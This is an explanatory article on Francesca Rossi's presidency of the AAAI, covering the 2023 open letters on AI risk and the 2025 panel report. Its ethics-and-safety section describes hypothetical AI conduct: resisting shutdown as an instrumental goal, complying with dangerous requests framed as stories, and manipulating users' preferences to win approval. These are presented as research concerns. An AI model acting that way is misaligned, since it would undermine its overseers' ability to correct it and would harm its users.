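# Francesca Rossi's presidency of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence

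## Rossi, the AAAI and the office of president

Francesca Rossi is an Italian computer scientist who leads IBM's work on the ethics of artificial intelligence. From July 2022 until early 2025 she was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an international scientific society that runs conferences and publishes research. Four months into her term, OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 she and 18 other current, past and incoming presidents of the society signed a public letter on managing AI's progress and risks. In her last months in office she led a panel of researchers that wrote a long report on the future of the field.

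### The society and its president

The AAAI was founded in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who helped to start the field in the 1950s, were among its first presidents. The society reported over 8,000 members in universities, government and industry in its *AI Action Plan RFI Response*, submitted to the US government in March 2025. Its 2026 conference in Singapore drew 10,000 people, according to *Collaborative AI Conversations* (2026), Association Adviser's interview with the society's executive director, Meredith Ellison.

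The AAAI is a California nonprofit whose bylaws define its purpose as promoting AI research and the "responsible use" of AI. People in the field use "responsible AI" to mean rules and practices that make AI fair, transparent, accountable and safe. The society can push for such rules, but its tax status bars it from backing candidates or making lobbying a substantial part of its work. It can still give advice, and in the 2025 submission it asked the US government for more research money and for 10% annual growth in the staff of the government's AI Safety Institute.

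Under the bylaws, the president is the "principal executive officer." The president chairs the meetings, can call special ones, and, subject to a vote of the Executive Council, chooses the heads of the standing committees, including the one that plans the conferences. The president can also set up committees to study an issue and make recommendations, with the consent of the other senior officers. Presidents presumably use this power to create presidential panels.

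The Executive Council has final authority, and the president has one of its sixteen votes. Members elect twelve councilors, and the officers hold the other four votes. The council can expel a member only after a hearing and by a two-thirds vote, so a president cannot discipline anyone alone. Nobody in the society has authority over the companies where many members work. A president who speaks out on policy therefore has an audience and a reputation but no power to enforce anything, and the president's opinion does not become the society's position without the council. The signers of the 2023 letter described themselves on the AAAI website as researchers who had served in leadership positions in the association.

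### Rossi's work and posts

Rossi became known for her work on constraint reasoning. A constraint problem consists of unknowns, the values each can take, and rules about which combinations are allowed. In timetabling, a standard example, the unknowns are the time and room of each lecture, and one rule is that no room holds two lectures at once. A program called a solver searches for an arrangement that breaks no rule, and anyone can check its answer against the rules. Constraint reasoning is a branch of symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic rather than patterns learned from data.

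Real timetables also involve preferences. A lecturer may be able to teach at eight in the morning but much prefer not to. Rossi worked on ways to represent such preferences, and then on what to do when several people's preferences conflict, a subject called computational social choice. Conflicts can be hard to resolve even with three voters and three options. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences form a cycle, so no option wins. Any system that acts for a group has to settle cases like this, and the method it uses favors some people over others.

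Her later research on ethics uses much of the same material. She has studied how to place ethical constraints on systems that learn by trial and error, and how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences. Both topics are relevant to alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to.

Rossi earned her doctorate at the University of Pisa in 1993, taught there until 1998, and then moved to the University of Padua, where she became a full professor in 2001. After a year at Harvard, she joined IBM Research in New York in 2015 but kept her Padua post until 2018. The Female Quotient's short profile *Francesca Rossi* attributes the move to her belief that people stop learning if they stay within their own area. IBM made her its global leader for AI ethics in 2017, and she has co-chaired its AI ethics board since 2019. Her title is now Global Leader for Responsible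 AI and AI Governance.

By the time she became president, she also held many outside posts. Since 2016 she had been on the board of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large technology companies set up to work out good practice. She served on the European Commission's expert group on AI in 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 she joined the steering committee of the Global Partnership on AI, which governments created. In 2023 she co-chaired a group on AI futures at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. She has also sat since 2015 on the scientific advisory board of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that in March 2023 published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

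Rossi's job at IBM raises a question about her independence, since IBM sells AI. The AAAI's bylaws limit how many council members may be "interested persons," but the term covers people whom the society itself pays and their relatives, not executives of AI companies. Rossi was not unusual in this respect (Eric Horvitz, president from 2007 to 2009, worked at Microsoft), and the members elected her. Still, she holds a senior position at a company that would be affected by the regulation on which she gives her views.

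### When her term ended

Two end dates for Rossi's presidency are in circulation, 2024 and 2025. The later one is right.

The earlier date comes from the original plan. On 28 July 2022 the AAAI (2022) announced that members had elected Stephen Smith, a robotics professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as president-elect. He was to serve two years as president-elect from July and then two as president, which would put the handover in July 2024. Carnegie Mellon University's *Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence Names Professor Steve Smith* also gave 2024 as the year he would take over. Rossi signed the 2023 letter as president "2022-2024."

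She was still in office the following winter. She signed the introduction to her panel's report, which the AAAI (2025) published in March 2025, as "AAAI President, 2022-2025," and the AAAI's list of past officers gives the same years. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) calls her the "outgoing" president at that year's conference. The handover probably came on 1 March 2025, which would make her term about two years and eight months. Under the bylaws, new officers take office at the end of the annual meeting of members. According to the AAAI's conference program, that meeting was at 5:45 p.m. on 1 March in Philadelphia, after Rossi gave her presidential address and presented the panel's work.

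Neither Rossi nor the society seems to have explained the delay in public, but councilors' terms seem to have been extended too. Councilors serve for three years, so the four who joined in July 2022 should have left in 2025, yet a 2025 AAAI list of officers shows them staying through 2026. On the list of past councilors, one group's terms ended in 2023 and the next group's in 2025, with nobody leaving in 2024. This would happen if the society moved its changeover from July to the annual conference, which is now held in winter and is when the bylaws schedule the changeover. This is a guess from lists of names, but it fits them better than the idea that the council extended Rossi's term in particular. Martha Pollack's presidency was also an unusual length, running only from 2009 to 2010, although the normal term has been two years since 1985.

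The extra months mattered because the panel began its work in summer 2024, about when Rossi would otherwise have stepped down. Smith has since succeeded her, and the AAAI now lists Rossi as past president. In that role, she chairs the committee that nominates future leaders.

### The panel of 2008-2009

Rossi's presidential panel on the future of AI had a precedent. In 2008 Horvitz, then president, commissioned the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, Rossi's immediate predecessor as president. Seven of its 25 members, including Horvitz and Selman, also sat on Rossi's panel some fifteen years later.

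The AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. A machine that matches people across most intellectual tasks is now usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and there is no agreed test for it. The AAAI also asked the panel to respond to worries about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences," and to consider whether researchers needed guidelines or whether policies should constrain what autonomous systems do. Part of the background to the request was the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion," in which a machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one still, until people are far behind.

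Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, described how the panel split its work among three teams, which covered near-term opportunities and concerns, speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. After some months of email and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

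In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming "singularity" and large-scale loss of human control over intelligent systems. The long-term group wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and to turn attention to nearer problems. Still, panelists agreed that more research into understanding and verifying the full range of behavior of complex systems would be valuable for reducing surprises. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

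The panel's discussion of nearer-term problems has held up better than the reassurance. It considered criminals or hostile governments using machine learning in malware, who would be liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake, and what happens when machines display feelings they do not have. It also called for systems that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainty to people.

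Horvitz and Selman reported skepticism about loss of control without saying how many held the view or giving much of an argument for it. They did describe the mood of the field. The biologists of 1975 had met during a moratorium on their own research, after a run of fast discoveries, whereas AI researchers in 2009 spoke of their progress as somewhat disappointing. A judgment based on slow progress should be reconsidered when progress speeds up, and the chairs' own accounts suggest that this one was. In later slides titled *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had struck its members as alarmist. He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

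The panel's findings may never have gone beyond the interim report of 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2012) still called it interim when they reprinted it in a book, as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. The panel did have a lasting effect according to Horvitz, who traced to it the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford University project that commissions a new assessment of the field every few years.

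### What changed after ChatGPT

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. According to The Female Quotient, Rossi likes to remind people that AI did not begin with ChatGPT and has more than 70 years of work behind it. But much had changed by the time she left office.

She discussed those changes near the end of her term with Murray Campbell, a fellow researcher at IBM. *How close are we to real AI reasoning?*, IBM Research's short write-up of the conversation, lists hardware, computing resources and benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare systems, as far more prominent than when she started. Rossi considered the rise of reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in steps before answering, one of the biggest developments. Programmers wrote the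 reasoning into early AI systems, but it now emerges from training. She and Campbell discussed how far such a system can examine its own thinking, how confident it can be in its answers, and how much autonomy people should give it.

IBM's write-up does not mention ChatGPT, and some of these trends were under way before 2022, so ChatGPT cannot explain all of them. Rossi's interest in reasoning also predates it. She discussed "fast and slow" AI with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in 2021, and her farewell address in Philadelphia was on AI reasoning and "System 2" thinking, Kahneman's term for the slow, deliberate kind. Language models are a large change for someone who started out in constraint solvers, because they can produce a chain of steps that reads well but is wrong, whereas a solver's answer either satisfies the rules or does not.

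In her introduction to the panel's report, Rossi wrote that the hardware current research needs is easier to get in companies than in universities, and that more and more researchers work in companies as a result. This leaves universities unsure of their role in AI research and of how to keep students and recruit faculty. The field also depends more on careful experiments and good tests, because researchers now often study behavior that emerges from training rather than designed and validated properties.

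Rossi also described the number of AI papers as growing exponentially, faster than peer review could comfortably handle, and wrote that many areas of the field now accept the release of papers before peer review. This was a practical problem for the AAAI because reviewing papers is a large part of its work. Ellison told Association Adviser in 2026 that the society's conferences receive tens of thousands of submissions.

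## How AAAI leaders and Rossi answered the AI risk debate

ChatGPT set off a public debate about how dangerous AI might become, and three groups tried to influence it with open letters in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, first called for a six-month pause. Rossi and 18 other AAAI presidents then published a letter asking for more research, more openness and sensible rules on how people use AI. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

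### The presidents' letter

On the AAAI website, the presidents said they wanted to offer "a balanced perspective" and began with AI's benefits. They wrote that AI already powers navigation systems, sorts billions of letters and plays a part in thousands of cancer screenings a day. They also said it had revealed the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins in the previous two years. These were predictions rather than laboratory measurements, and the number was low, because Google DeepMind's public database had passed 200 million by mid-2022. The presidents expected AI to matter more and more in healthcare, climate, education and engineering.

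The presidents covered the risks in one sentence, writing that AI systems can make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, hand new tools to bad actors and affect jobs. They did not rank these risks or estimate their likelihood. All five were familiar before ChatGPT, so few readers would have disputed the list. But it does not address whether the newest systems were dangerous in some new way, which many people were asking that spring, and the letter does not mention ChatGPT or GPT-4.

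The presidents looked first to technology for remedies. They suggested that AI could help oversee other AI systems and catch their failures, and that cryptography and better interface design could also help. Cryptographic methods can, for example, let several hospitals train a shared model without showing one another their patients' records. They also saw a role for standards, laws and regulations, but proposed no particular law.

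They asked governments to encourage good risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications", stop criminal uses and give scientists enough resources to study large-scale models. They asked technology companies to give university researchers access to their models and expertise, and to share what they are doing about safety and fairness. They also asked the AAAI and its members to do more on safety and ethics, reward good work on these subjects and make room for them at the main conferences.

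None of these requests included a deadline or an amount of money, so it would be hard to tell whether a government or a company had met them. Rossi and her successor, Stephen Smith, were best placed to act on the one made to the AAAI.

The presidents did not ask for any halt or mention extinction or loss of control. The closest they came was encouraging study of both the short-term and the "longer-term effects" of AI on people and society.

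The letter is undated. The National CIO Review's *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, a summary of a New York Times report from 1 May 2023, placed it in March. It came out after the pause letter, dated 22 March, so it most likely appeared in late March or early April. The summary said the AAAI had "warned of the risks of AI" and mentioned the letter right after the call for a moratorium. This is misleading, because the letter starts with the postal service and cancer screening. The summary also attributed the warning to the society, although the presidents wrote that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their institutions. The mistake was easy to make because the letter carried 19 AAAI titles and appeared on the AAAI's own website.

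### The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months. Other AI work could continue. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key players, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. These protocols should make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt."

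Both the pause letter's signatories and the AAAI presidents worried about jobs and wanted regulation and public money for research, but they disagreed about where to intervene. The pause letter's signatories believed that labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, and they asked whether society should risk losing control of its civilization. If they were right, training such a system is already a hazard. They therefore wanted new authorities to track the most capable systems and the large pools of computing power behind them. The presidents wanted governments to regulate applications, stepping in when somebody puts a system to use.

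The difference matters for language models because the same model can tutor a student or write thousands of scam emails, and its developer cannot know in advance which it will do. Rules on applications can be strict about medical diagnosis while leaving research alone, and they address harms that people can observe. They do much less about criminals, who ignore them, or about a dangerous ability that nobody notices until the model is in wide use. A limit on training would come early enough to help with both, but it would also delay many harmless uses and require some way to decide which systems are too powerful. The pause letter used GPT-4 as the threshold but gave no way to compare other systems with it.

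A person could want both kinds of rule, and Bart Selman, Rossi's predecessor as AAAI president, signed both letters. He is the only one of the 19 presidents on the institute's list of prominent signatories, which has just over a hundred names out of 27,565 signatures as of 5 May 2023. Rossi is not on the list, and neither is Alan Mackworth, president from 2005 to 2007. Rossi's absence is good evidence that she did not sign, because the institute identified Selman as a past AAAI president and was unlikely to omit the current one, who was also on its scientific advisory board. The list is weaker evidence about Mackworth and the others. At least six people on it gave their AAAI fellowship, an honor for senior researchers, as a credential, so the pause had support among the society's senior researchers.

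The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was much shorter. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The center kept the text brief to help people voice concern about the most severe risks, which many found difficult, and wanted experts to see how many others shared the concern. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of the statement's release, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those three could sign without changing their plans, since the statement didn't call for a pause, a law or a budget.

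Eric Horvitz signed both the statement and the presidents' letter. He and Selman had chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported skepticism about machines escaping human control, and in 2023 each of them signed one of the two more alarmed texts. So although the presidents' letter does not mention extinction, its 19 signers cannot all have thought the idea foolish. The letter probably contained what they could agree on despite their different opinions. Rossi is not among the several dozen names that the center displays with its statement, but these are only a fraction of the full list.

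Thomas Dietterich, AAAI president from 2014 to 2016, disagreed. In a discussion that AIhub (2023) published in July, he called talk of existential threats a distraction from more immediate ones, such as fraud and attacks on people's judgment. He described an acquaintance who received a call from a supposedly kidnapped daughter and took about an hour to work out that the voice was synthetic. He also argued that nobody can properly assess existential threats or say which is more likely, and added that every species eventually goes extinct.

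Dietterich also questioned motives. He said donors worried about existential threats mainly funded both organizations, and he compared the two texts to politicians' fundraising letters. Companies such as OpenAI might gain if the alarm led to rules that kept out competitors. He accepted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, were sincere, but thought others might be exploiting them.

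Dietterich's point about immediate threats is the strongest of these. His remark about extinct species does not help his case, because people care whether extinction comes in a million years or in fifty. The argument from motives is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it cannot show they are false, and Dietterich admitted that he did not know the company people personally. In the same discussion, Sanmay Das of George Mason University also doubted that AI was a risk on the scale of nuclear war, but he questioned his own view when people he greatly respected said that it was. He had not foreseen how fast language technology would develop.

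### Rules on authorship and licenses

The AAAI also sets rules for its own publications, including one about ChatGPT, which Rossi explained in *Interview with Francesca Rossi* (Rafai, 2024). Rafai interviewed her at the IJCAI, a large international AI conference, probably in August 2023, and AIhub published the interview in March 2024.

She said that under the policy, a generative AI tool cannot be an author of a paper, but researchers may use one and should declare it if they do. Her reason was that an author is responsible for everything in the paper, and an AI system cannot be held responsible. Other associations and publishers had reached the same conclusion.

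Suppose a language model drafts nine tenths of a paper from a researcher's results and rough outline, and the researcher reads it through and submits it. Rossi's argument still holds in one respect. If the paper contains an invented reference, editors can demand a correction from the researcher and refuse later submissions, but neither measure would have any effect on the model. The researcher is therefore the only possible author, and has a good reason to check the draft.

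But readers also use authorship to learn who did the work, and here the rule is less satisfactory because the researcher gets credit for writing that a machine did. A declaration helps only if it is honest and detailed, since "we used ChatGPT" could cover anything from fixing commas to writing the central argument. Human coauthors do not fully meet the standard either, because on a paper with a dozen authors, the statistician often cannot vouch for the chemistry.

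A harder case is a paper with a proof or an analysis that the researcher cannot follow. The researcher can accept the blame for errors but cannot find them. On Rossi's reasoning, such a paper arguably has no proper author, so the researcher should not submit it until somebody has checked it. The rule is useful here, provided that "responsible" means able to defend the contents as well as willing to take the consequences.

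The other measure is voluntary. The AAAI announced that researchers with accepted papers could release their code and trained models under a license from the RAIL (Responsible AI Licenses) Initiative. Anyone can get the material for free if they follow certain restrictions on what they use it for. Ordinary open-source licenses cannot include such restrictions, because the standard definition of open source rules them out.

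Like the presidents' letter, the license addresses how AI is used. It lets a researcher publish a face-recognition model, for example, while forbidding certain kinds of surveillance. The license is difficult to enforce because somebody has to discover the misuse, and the researcher then has to be willing and able to go to court, perhaps in another country. It may well influence a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but it will not stop a criminal who has already downloaded the model. Authors who dislike the restrictions can also choose another license.

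### Rossi on regulation and on slowing AI

Rossi discussed the new systems at length in early 2023, shortly after the AAAI's annual conference, on the podcast of London Futurists, a group that discusses long-term technological change. According to the notes for the episode, *ChatGPT raises old and new concerns*, much of the conversation was about older problems that ChatGPT had made worse. Bias, privacy and copyright became harder to manage because developers had trained the new models on huge collections of uncurated data. Developers had also optimized the models for well-formed language rather than accuracy. Bias and privacy came up again in the presidents' letter soon afterwards.

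She and her hosts also asked whether the methods of "AI ethics" and "responsible AI," which deal with existing systems, would be adequate for the alignment and safety problems of AGI. An audit for bias compares a system's decisions across groups of people, and it works because auditors can recognize a bad decision. It would be much less useful for a system able to mislead its auditors. They discussed, too, how to design lasting regulation with some parts that can change quickly. A law might set general duties and let officials update the list of systems the duties apply to.

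In the IJCAI interview, Rossi told Rafai that regulation was "obviously essential" but would not fix everything, mainly because governments make laws much more slowly than technology advances. She said companies therefore also need internal rules, and that standards, certification and audits have a role. She did not think it was enough to patch problems after they appeared.

Most people in the debate would agree that law develops more slowly than AI, but that does not mean companies should fill the gap. The alternatives include speeding up lawmaking or, as the pause letter's signatories wanted, slowing down AI development. A company can adopt internal rules at once, but it can drop them just as fast and will be tempted to when under pressure from competitors. This is presumably why Rossi also wanted outside audits and law, but she did not explain who would make a company submit to an audit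 before the law caught up.

In February 2024, Rossi took part in a debate in Cannes on slowing AI research. Italian journalists raised the subject again in the fall of 2026, after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for a slowdown and President Trump had replied that holding back would favor China.

In an October interview with the Italian magazine Formiche, *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA* (Covato, 2026), Rossi said that agreement between the United States and China was difficult but possible because they share some interests. She said no country wants systems that escape control, are used for large-scale cyberattacks or destabilize public information. She thought agreement was most likely on technical matters such as international standards, testing methods and the sharing of safety practices.

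Here Rossi raised loss of control herself, which the presidents had not done in 2023. But she used it as an example of something rival governments could agree on, and did not say how likely she thought it was. When Covato asked which present risks were underrated, she named discrimination, people's declining trust in their ability to tell what is true, and too little preparation of workers for changing jobs. She thought the most underrated might be excessive reliance on machines, which can weaken people's judgment and ability to learn. The question was about present risks, so her answer does not show that she considers future ones less serious.

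Rossi was blunter in November, when she said at an event of the Adnkronos news agency that "stopping or slowing a global process is impossible" (Pulcini, 2026, *Rossi (Ibm): "Rallentare lo sviluppo dell'Ai è impossibile"*). A fuller extract in Zazoom's *Rossi Ibm* (2026) gives two reasons. Some developers might agree to slow down, but others would not. The proposal to slow down also treats developing new capabilities as separate from developing governance, and she wants the two to go together.

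Her first reason, feasibility, is persuasive against a complete worldwide halt, which a single determined country could defeat, but less so against slowing down, which comes in degrees. If the few leading companies took longer over each new model, the most advanced systems would arrive later, at least until somebody else caught up. Her reason is also in some tension with what she had said in October. If no country wants systems that escape control, that shared interest could in principle support an agreement on pace as well as one on testing. Rossi could answer that a common testing standard requires little of a country, while a pause puts whoever keeps to it at a disadvantage and rewards whoever cheats. That distinction is reasonable, but it shows only that a slowdown would be hard to achieve.

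Her second reason does not apply to the 2023 pause letter. Its signatories wanted a six-month pause so that labs, experts and governments could work on safety protocols and regulation. Her reason is a better objection to a pause with no plan for using the time.

### The objection about IBM

In May 2023 Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer at Rossi's employer, IBM, urged a US Senate subcommittee to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. IBM called this policy "precision regulation." The presidents' request that governments "insightfully regulate applications" is similar. A critic could fairly ask whether Rossi, as head of a scientific society, had helped make her employer's policy look like a scientific consensus.

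IBM had something to gain from rules on the uses of AI instead of limits on powerful models. Limits on models would apply to developers, possibly including IBM, while rules on uses apply largely to customers, such as a bank that screens loan applicants.

The usual reply is that most of the signatories were academics. Fourteen of the 19 listed a university affiliation, and only three listed a company: Rossi, Horvitz of Microsoft and Manuela Veloso of JPMorgan Chase's AI research group. The count does not show who drafted the letter, and professors can have industry ties. But it would be strange for fourteen university researchers, several of them retired or close to it, to sign a text for IBM's benefit. Regulating uses was also a common idea well before 2023, and the European Commission had built its 2021 proposal for an AI law mostly around it. Working for IBM did not oblige anyone to oppose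 a pause either, since Grady Booch, who like Rossi holds the company's senior title of IBM Fellow, signed the pause letter.

The clearest self-interest in the presidents' letter is academic. University researchers asked governments for resources to study large models and companies for access to them. They had a good argument, because outsiders cannot check a system they cannot run, but they would also have been the first to benefit.

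The resemblance to IBM's policy is therefore weak evidence that the company influenced the letter. The objection applies more strongly to Rossi's statements in 2026. She gave both Italian interviews as IBM's global leader for responsible AI, with no fellow signatories. She told Covato that safety and competitiveness do not conflict, and argued that the real advantage will go to whoever builds trustworthy systems rather than the most powerful models. That may be true, but it is also what one would expect from a company whose own models are not among the most powerful. Her reasons have to be judged without the AAAI's authority.

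## The report on the future of AI research and its chapter on ethics and safety

Two years after the presidents' letter, the AAAI published the report of Rossi's presidential panel on the future of AI research. Two panelists directly addressed loss of control in the report and argued that researchers should stop treating AI's current harms and possible future dangers as separate problems.

### How the panel worked

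Rossi wrote in her introduction to the AAAI report that she had selected 24 experienced researchers, making a panel of 25 with herself. Ellison, the society's executive director, told Association Adviser that she and Rossi had worked together on possible topics and members. The panel then chose the main subjects and recruited fifteen more experts to help with particular chapters. They included Yoshua Bengio, who worked on AGI, and Bill Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia, who worked on hardware.

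The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, mostly online. The whole panel had a call every month, the team for each chapter held extra calls, and there was one full-day meeting in person in January 2025. AAAI staff also surveyed the society's community, and 475 people answered in whole or in part.

Rossi wanted to set out where AI research was heading at a time when news and social media carried contradictory claims about what AI could do. The panel avoided technical language so that policymakers, funding agencies and journalists could use the report. Ellison gave a simpler explanation, saying that AI was a hot topic in the media again and it seemed a good moment to point out how much research remained to be done. A society of researchers could be expected to think so, and its members would benefit if funders agreed. That doesn't make the view wrong, but it is relevant to how one reads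 the chapters, which all include a section on open research problems.

Rossi called the panel "very diverse." Its members' specialties ranged widely, from robotics to game theory, but 17 of the 25 listed institutions in the United States or Canada. Six listed institutions in Europe and two in Asia, none of them in China. No panelist listed OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which were building some of the most advanced models. Eight of the 25, including Rossi, had signed the presidents' letter. She therefore drew on people who had led the society before her, but this doesn't show that the letter led to the panel.

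The report has 17 chapters. Four cover kinds of AI or abilities that researchers want it to have: reasoning, agents (systems that act on a user's behalf), embodied AI such as robots, and AGI. The chapters on factuality and trustworthiness, evaluation, and ethics and safety are about whether people can rely on AI. Those on social good, sustainability and scientific discovery deal mainly with uses, and those on cognitive science, hardware and research in other disciplines deal with related fields. The other four cover the variety of research approaches, the role of universities, public perceptions of AI and geopolitics. According to AIhub's announcement, every chapter contains main takeaways, history, current trends, research challenges and a summary of the survey answers.

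According to a note at the front, the findings are the opinions of the panel members and not of their institutions or companies. The note does not specify whether every member agreed with every chapter, and they probably did not all agree with the one on ethics and safety. The panel included Thomas Dietterich, who had called talk of existential threats a distraction in 2023, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had signed the pause letter. Russell chaired the ethics and safety chapter with Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University, so it is safest to read it as their view.

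### Why Conitzer and Russell join ethics and safety

Conitzer and Russell begin by describing "ethics" and "safety" as imprecise, overlapping terms. Keeping a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians is a safety problem, while keeping a risk-assessment algorithm from discriminating is an ethical one. But discrimination can also endanger people, for example when police rely on an algorithm's predictions. A recommendation system that gradually leads its users to believe conspiracy theories raises both concerns. In all these examples, the goal is for AI to behave in ways that benefit people, although philosophers disagree about what counts as a benefit.

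Conitzer and Russell call it misleading to assume, as many people do, that "AI ethics researchers" study present harms such as discrimination while "AI safety researchers" study future ones such as human extinction. They argue that AI can be unsafe today, and that it would be morally wrong to build a system with a significant chance of wiping out humanity.

AI safety and AI ethics have overlapping concepts, but researchers who share a concept may still rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how divided the researchers are. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences, including the AAAI's own, and then examined who had co-written them. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of the papers accounted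 for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

Their sorting was rough because it relied on vocabulary. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists, so many individuals touch on both subjects. Researchers who work separately also do not necessarily disagree. Still, the researchers are divided in a way their subjects are not, which makes Conitzer and Russell's call for cooperation more relevant.

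They trace the division to the field's history. More than once, AI researchers had promised too much and then lost funding and respect, in periods the field calls "winters." Before the recent success of neural networks, even many people working on machine learning avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence." Researchers learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Nick Bostrom did it instead. The AAAI's own panel of 2008-2009, which was skeptical about loss of control, fits this account.

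When AI came into wide use, the people who worried about it formed two groups. Those concerned with immediate harms found somewhat more support in universities and set up conferences on fairness, accountability and ethics. Those who looked further ahead faced AI researchers' long-standing dislike of speculation. The groups worked together on some things, and both opposed weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

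Conitzer and Russell think that progress in AI has brought the two sets of concerns together. Their example is alignment, which had once seemed a futuristic question but had become part of product development. A few years earlier, they write, most researchers would have laughed at the idea of guiding a leading AI system with instructions in plain English. Yet Anthropic had trained a model partly by having it choose between possible responses according to written principles, one of which was to prefer the response that sounded most like a peaceful, ethical and wise person such as Gandhi.

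Meanwhile the older problems had got worse. Scammers could change their faces live on video calls with victims, and autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield. In one experiment, researchers reversed a sign in a system designed to avoid toxic molecules, and it produced highly toxic ones instead. This case is good evidence for the argument because it does not clearly belong to either group. The danger already exists, but it comes from the system's ability and will grow as that ability does.

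### The case for loss of control

The group that looked ahead worried about mass unemployment and people losing their sense of purpose, but most of all about losing control of the machines. Conitzer and Russell quote Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, who said in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control."

The reasoning starts from the difficulty of stating an objective correctly. Conitzer and Russell call this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. If people give a slightly wrong objective to a machine more capable than they are, it may pursue that objective and they may be unable to stop it. "Instrumental goals," which are useful for almost any purpose, make this worse. A machine told to keep a warehouse running cannot do so after being switched off, so it has a reason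 to resist shutdown even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

Conitzer and Russell attribute this reasoning to others, but with obvious sympathy, and they call self-preservation and acquiring resources "logical necessities" for pursuing almost any objective. That is too strong, because an objective can include stopping when asked. Russell has himself proposed machines that are unsure what people want and so have a reason to let people switch them off. The argument works only if developers fail to build such machines, and if the machines they do build pursue their goals consistently enough for instrumental reasons to matter. Both may turn out to be true, but the chapter doesn't estimate how likely either is.

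Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their work seem important and draws attention away from harms they are already causing. Conitzer and Russell reply that one can reasonably wonder whether a company gains from a story in which its product ends humanity. They concede that people may not respond effectively if they come to see extinction as inevitable, and that immediate harms deserve attention.

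Their reply is only partly convincing. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful, and it can present itself as more responsible than its competitors. But the objection is about what companies say, so it has much less force against university researchers, such as Conitzer and Russell, who reach the same conclusion.

### What they asked for

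Conitzer and Russell discussed extinction, loss of control and autonomous weapons, none of which the presidents had mentioned in their letter. They wrote that people currently lack the technical and regulatory means to deal with the risks. They also called existing approaches to alignment "extremely brittle" and doubted whether any of them was the right way to proceed. A brittle method works in ordinary conditions but fails when something changes. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request but comply when the user presents it as part of a story.

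On policy, the chapter calls for work across disciplines, continuous oversight and clearer responsibility, but it proposes no law or limit on training. Its section on research challenges consists mostly of questions, more than two dozen of them. One is whether developers should check a system before releasing it, design it to be safe from the start or monitor it continuously in use. Others are what the early signs would be that a system was escaping human control, and who is responsible when several groups each supply a component.

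Some of the questions concern research itself. Universities usually review experiments on human subjects in advance, but AI research has rarely gone through such a review. Conitzer and Russell asked whether it should, and whether review should be required for systems aimed at children. They also asked how academics could study the leading models, which companies build because of the cost. The presidents had wanted companies to share access, but Conitzer and Russell suggested that a researcher who depends on a company for its model may have too large a conflict of interest to judge it fairly.

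On alignment, the chapter on ethics and safety asked whose interests should count, whether those of people not yet born should be included, and how to stop a system from changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. This last problem is hard for any method that relies on human approval, because a system that persuades its users to expect less would score better without having improved.

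### What the survey respondents thought

In the survey, 67.5% of respondents to the questions on ethics and safety found the subject relevant or very relevant to their own research. The ethical challenges they most often considered pressing were misinformation (75%), privacy (58.75%) and responsibility (49.38%). 55.63% wanted the two research communities to coordinate more, and about three quarters thought joint conferences would help.

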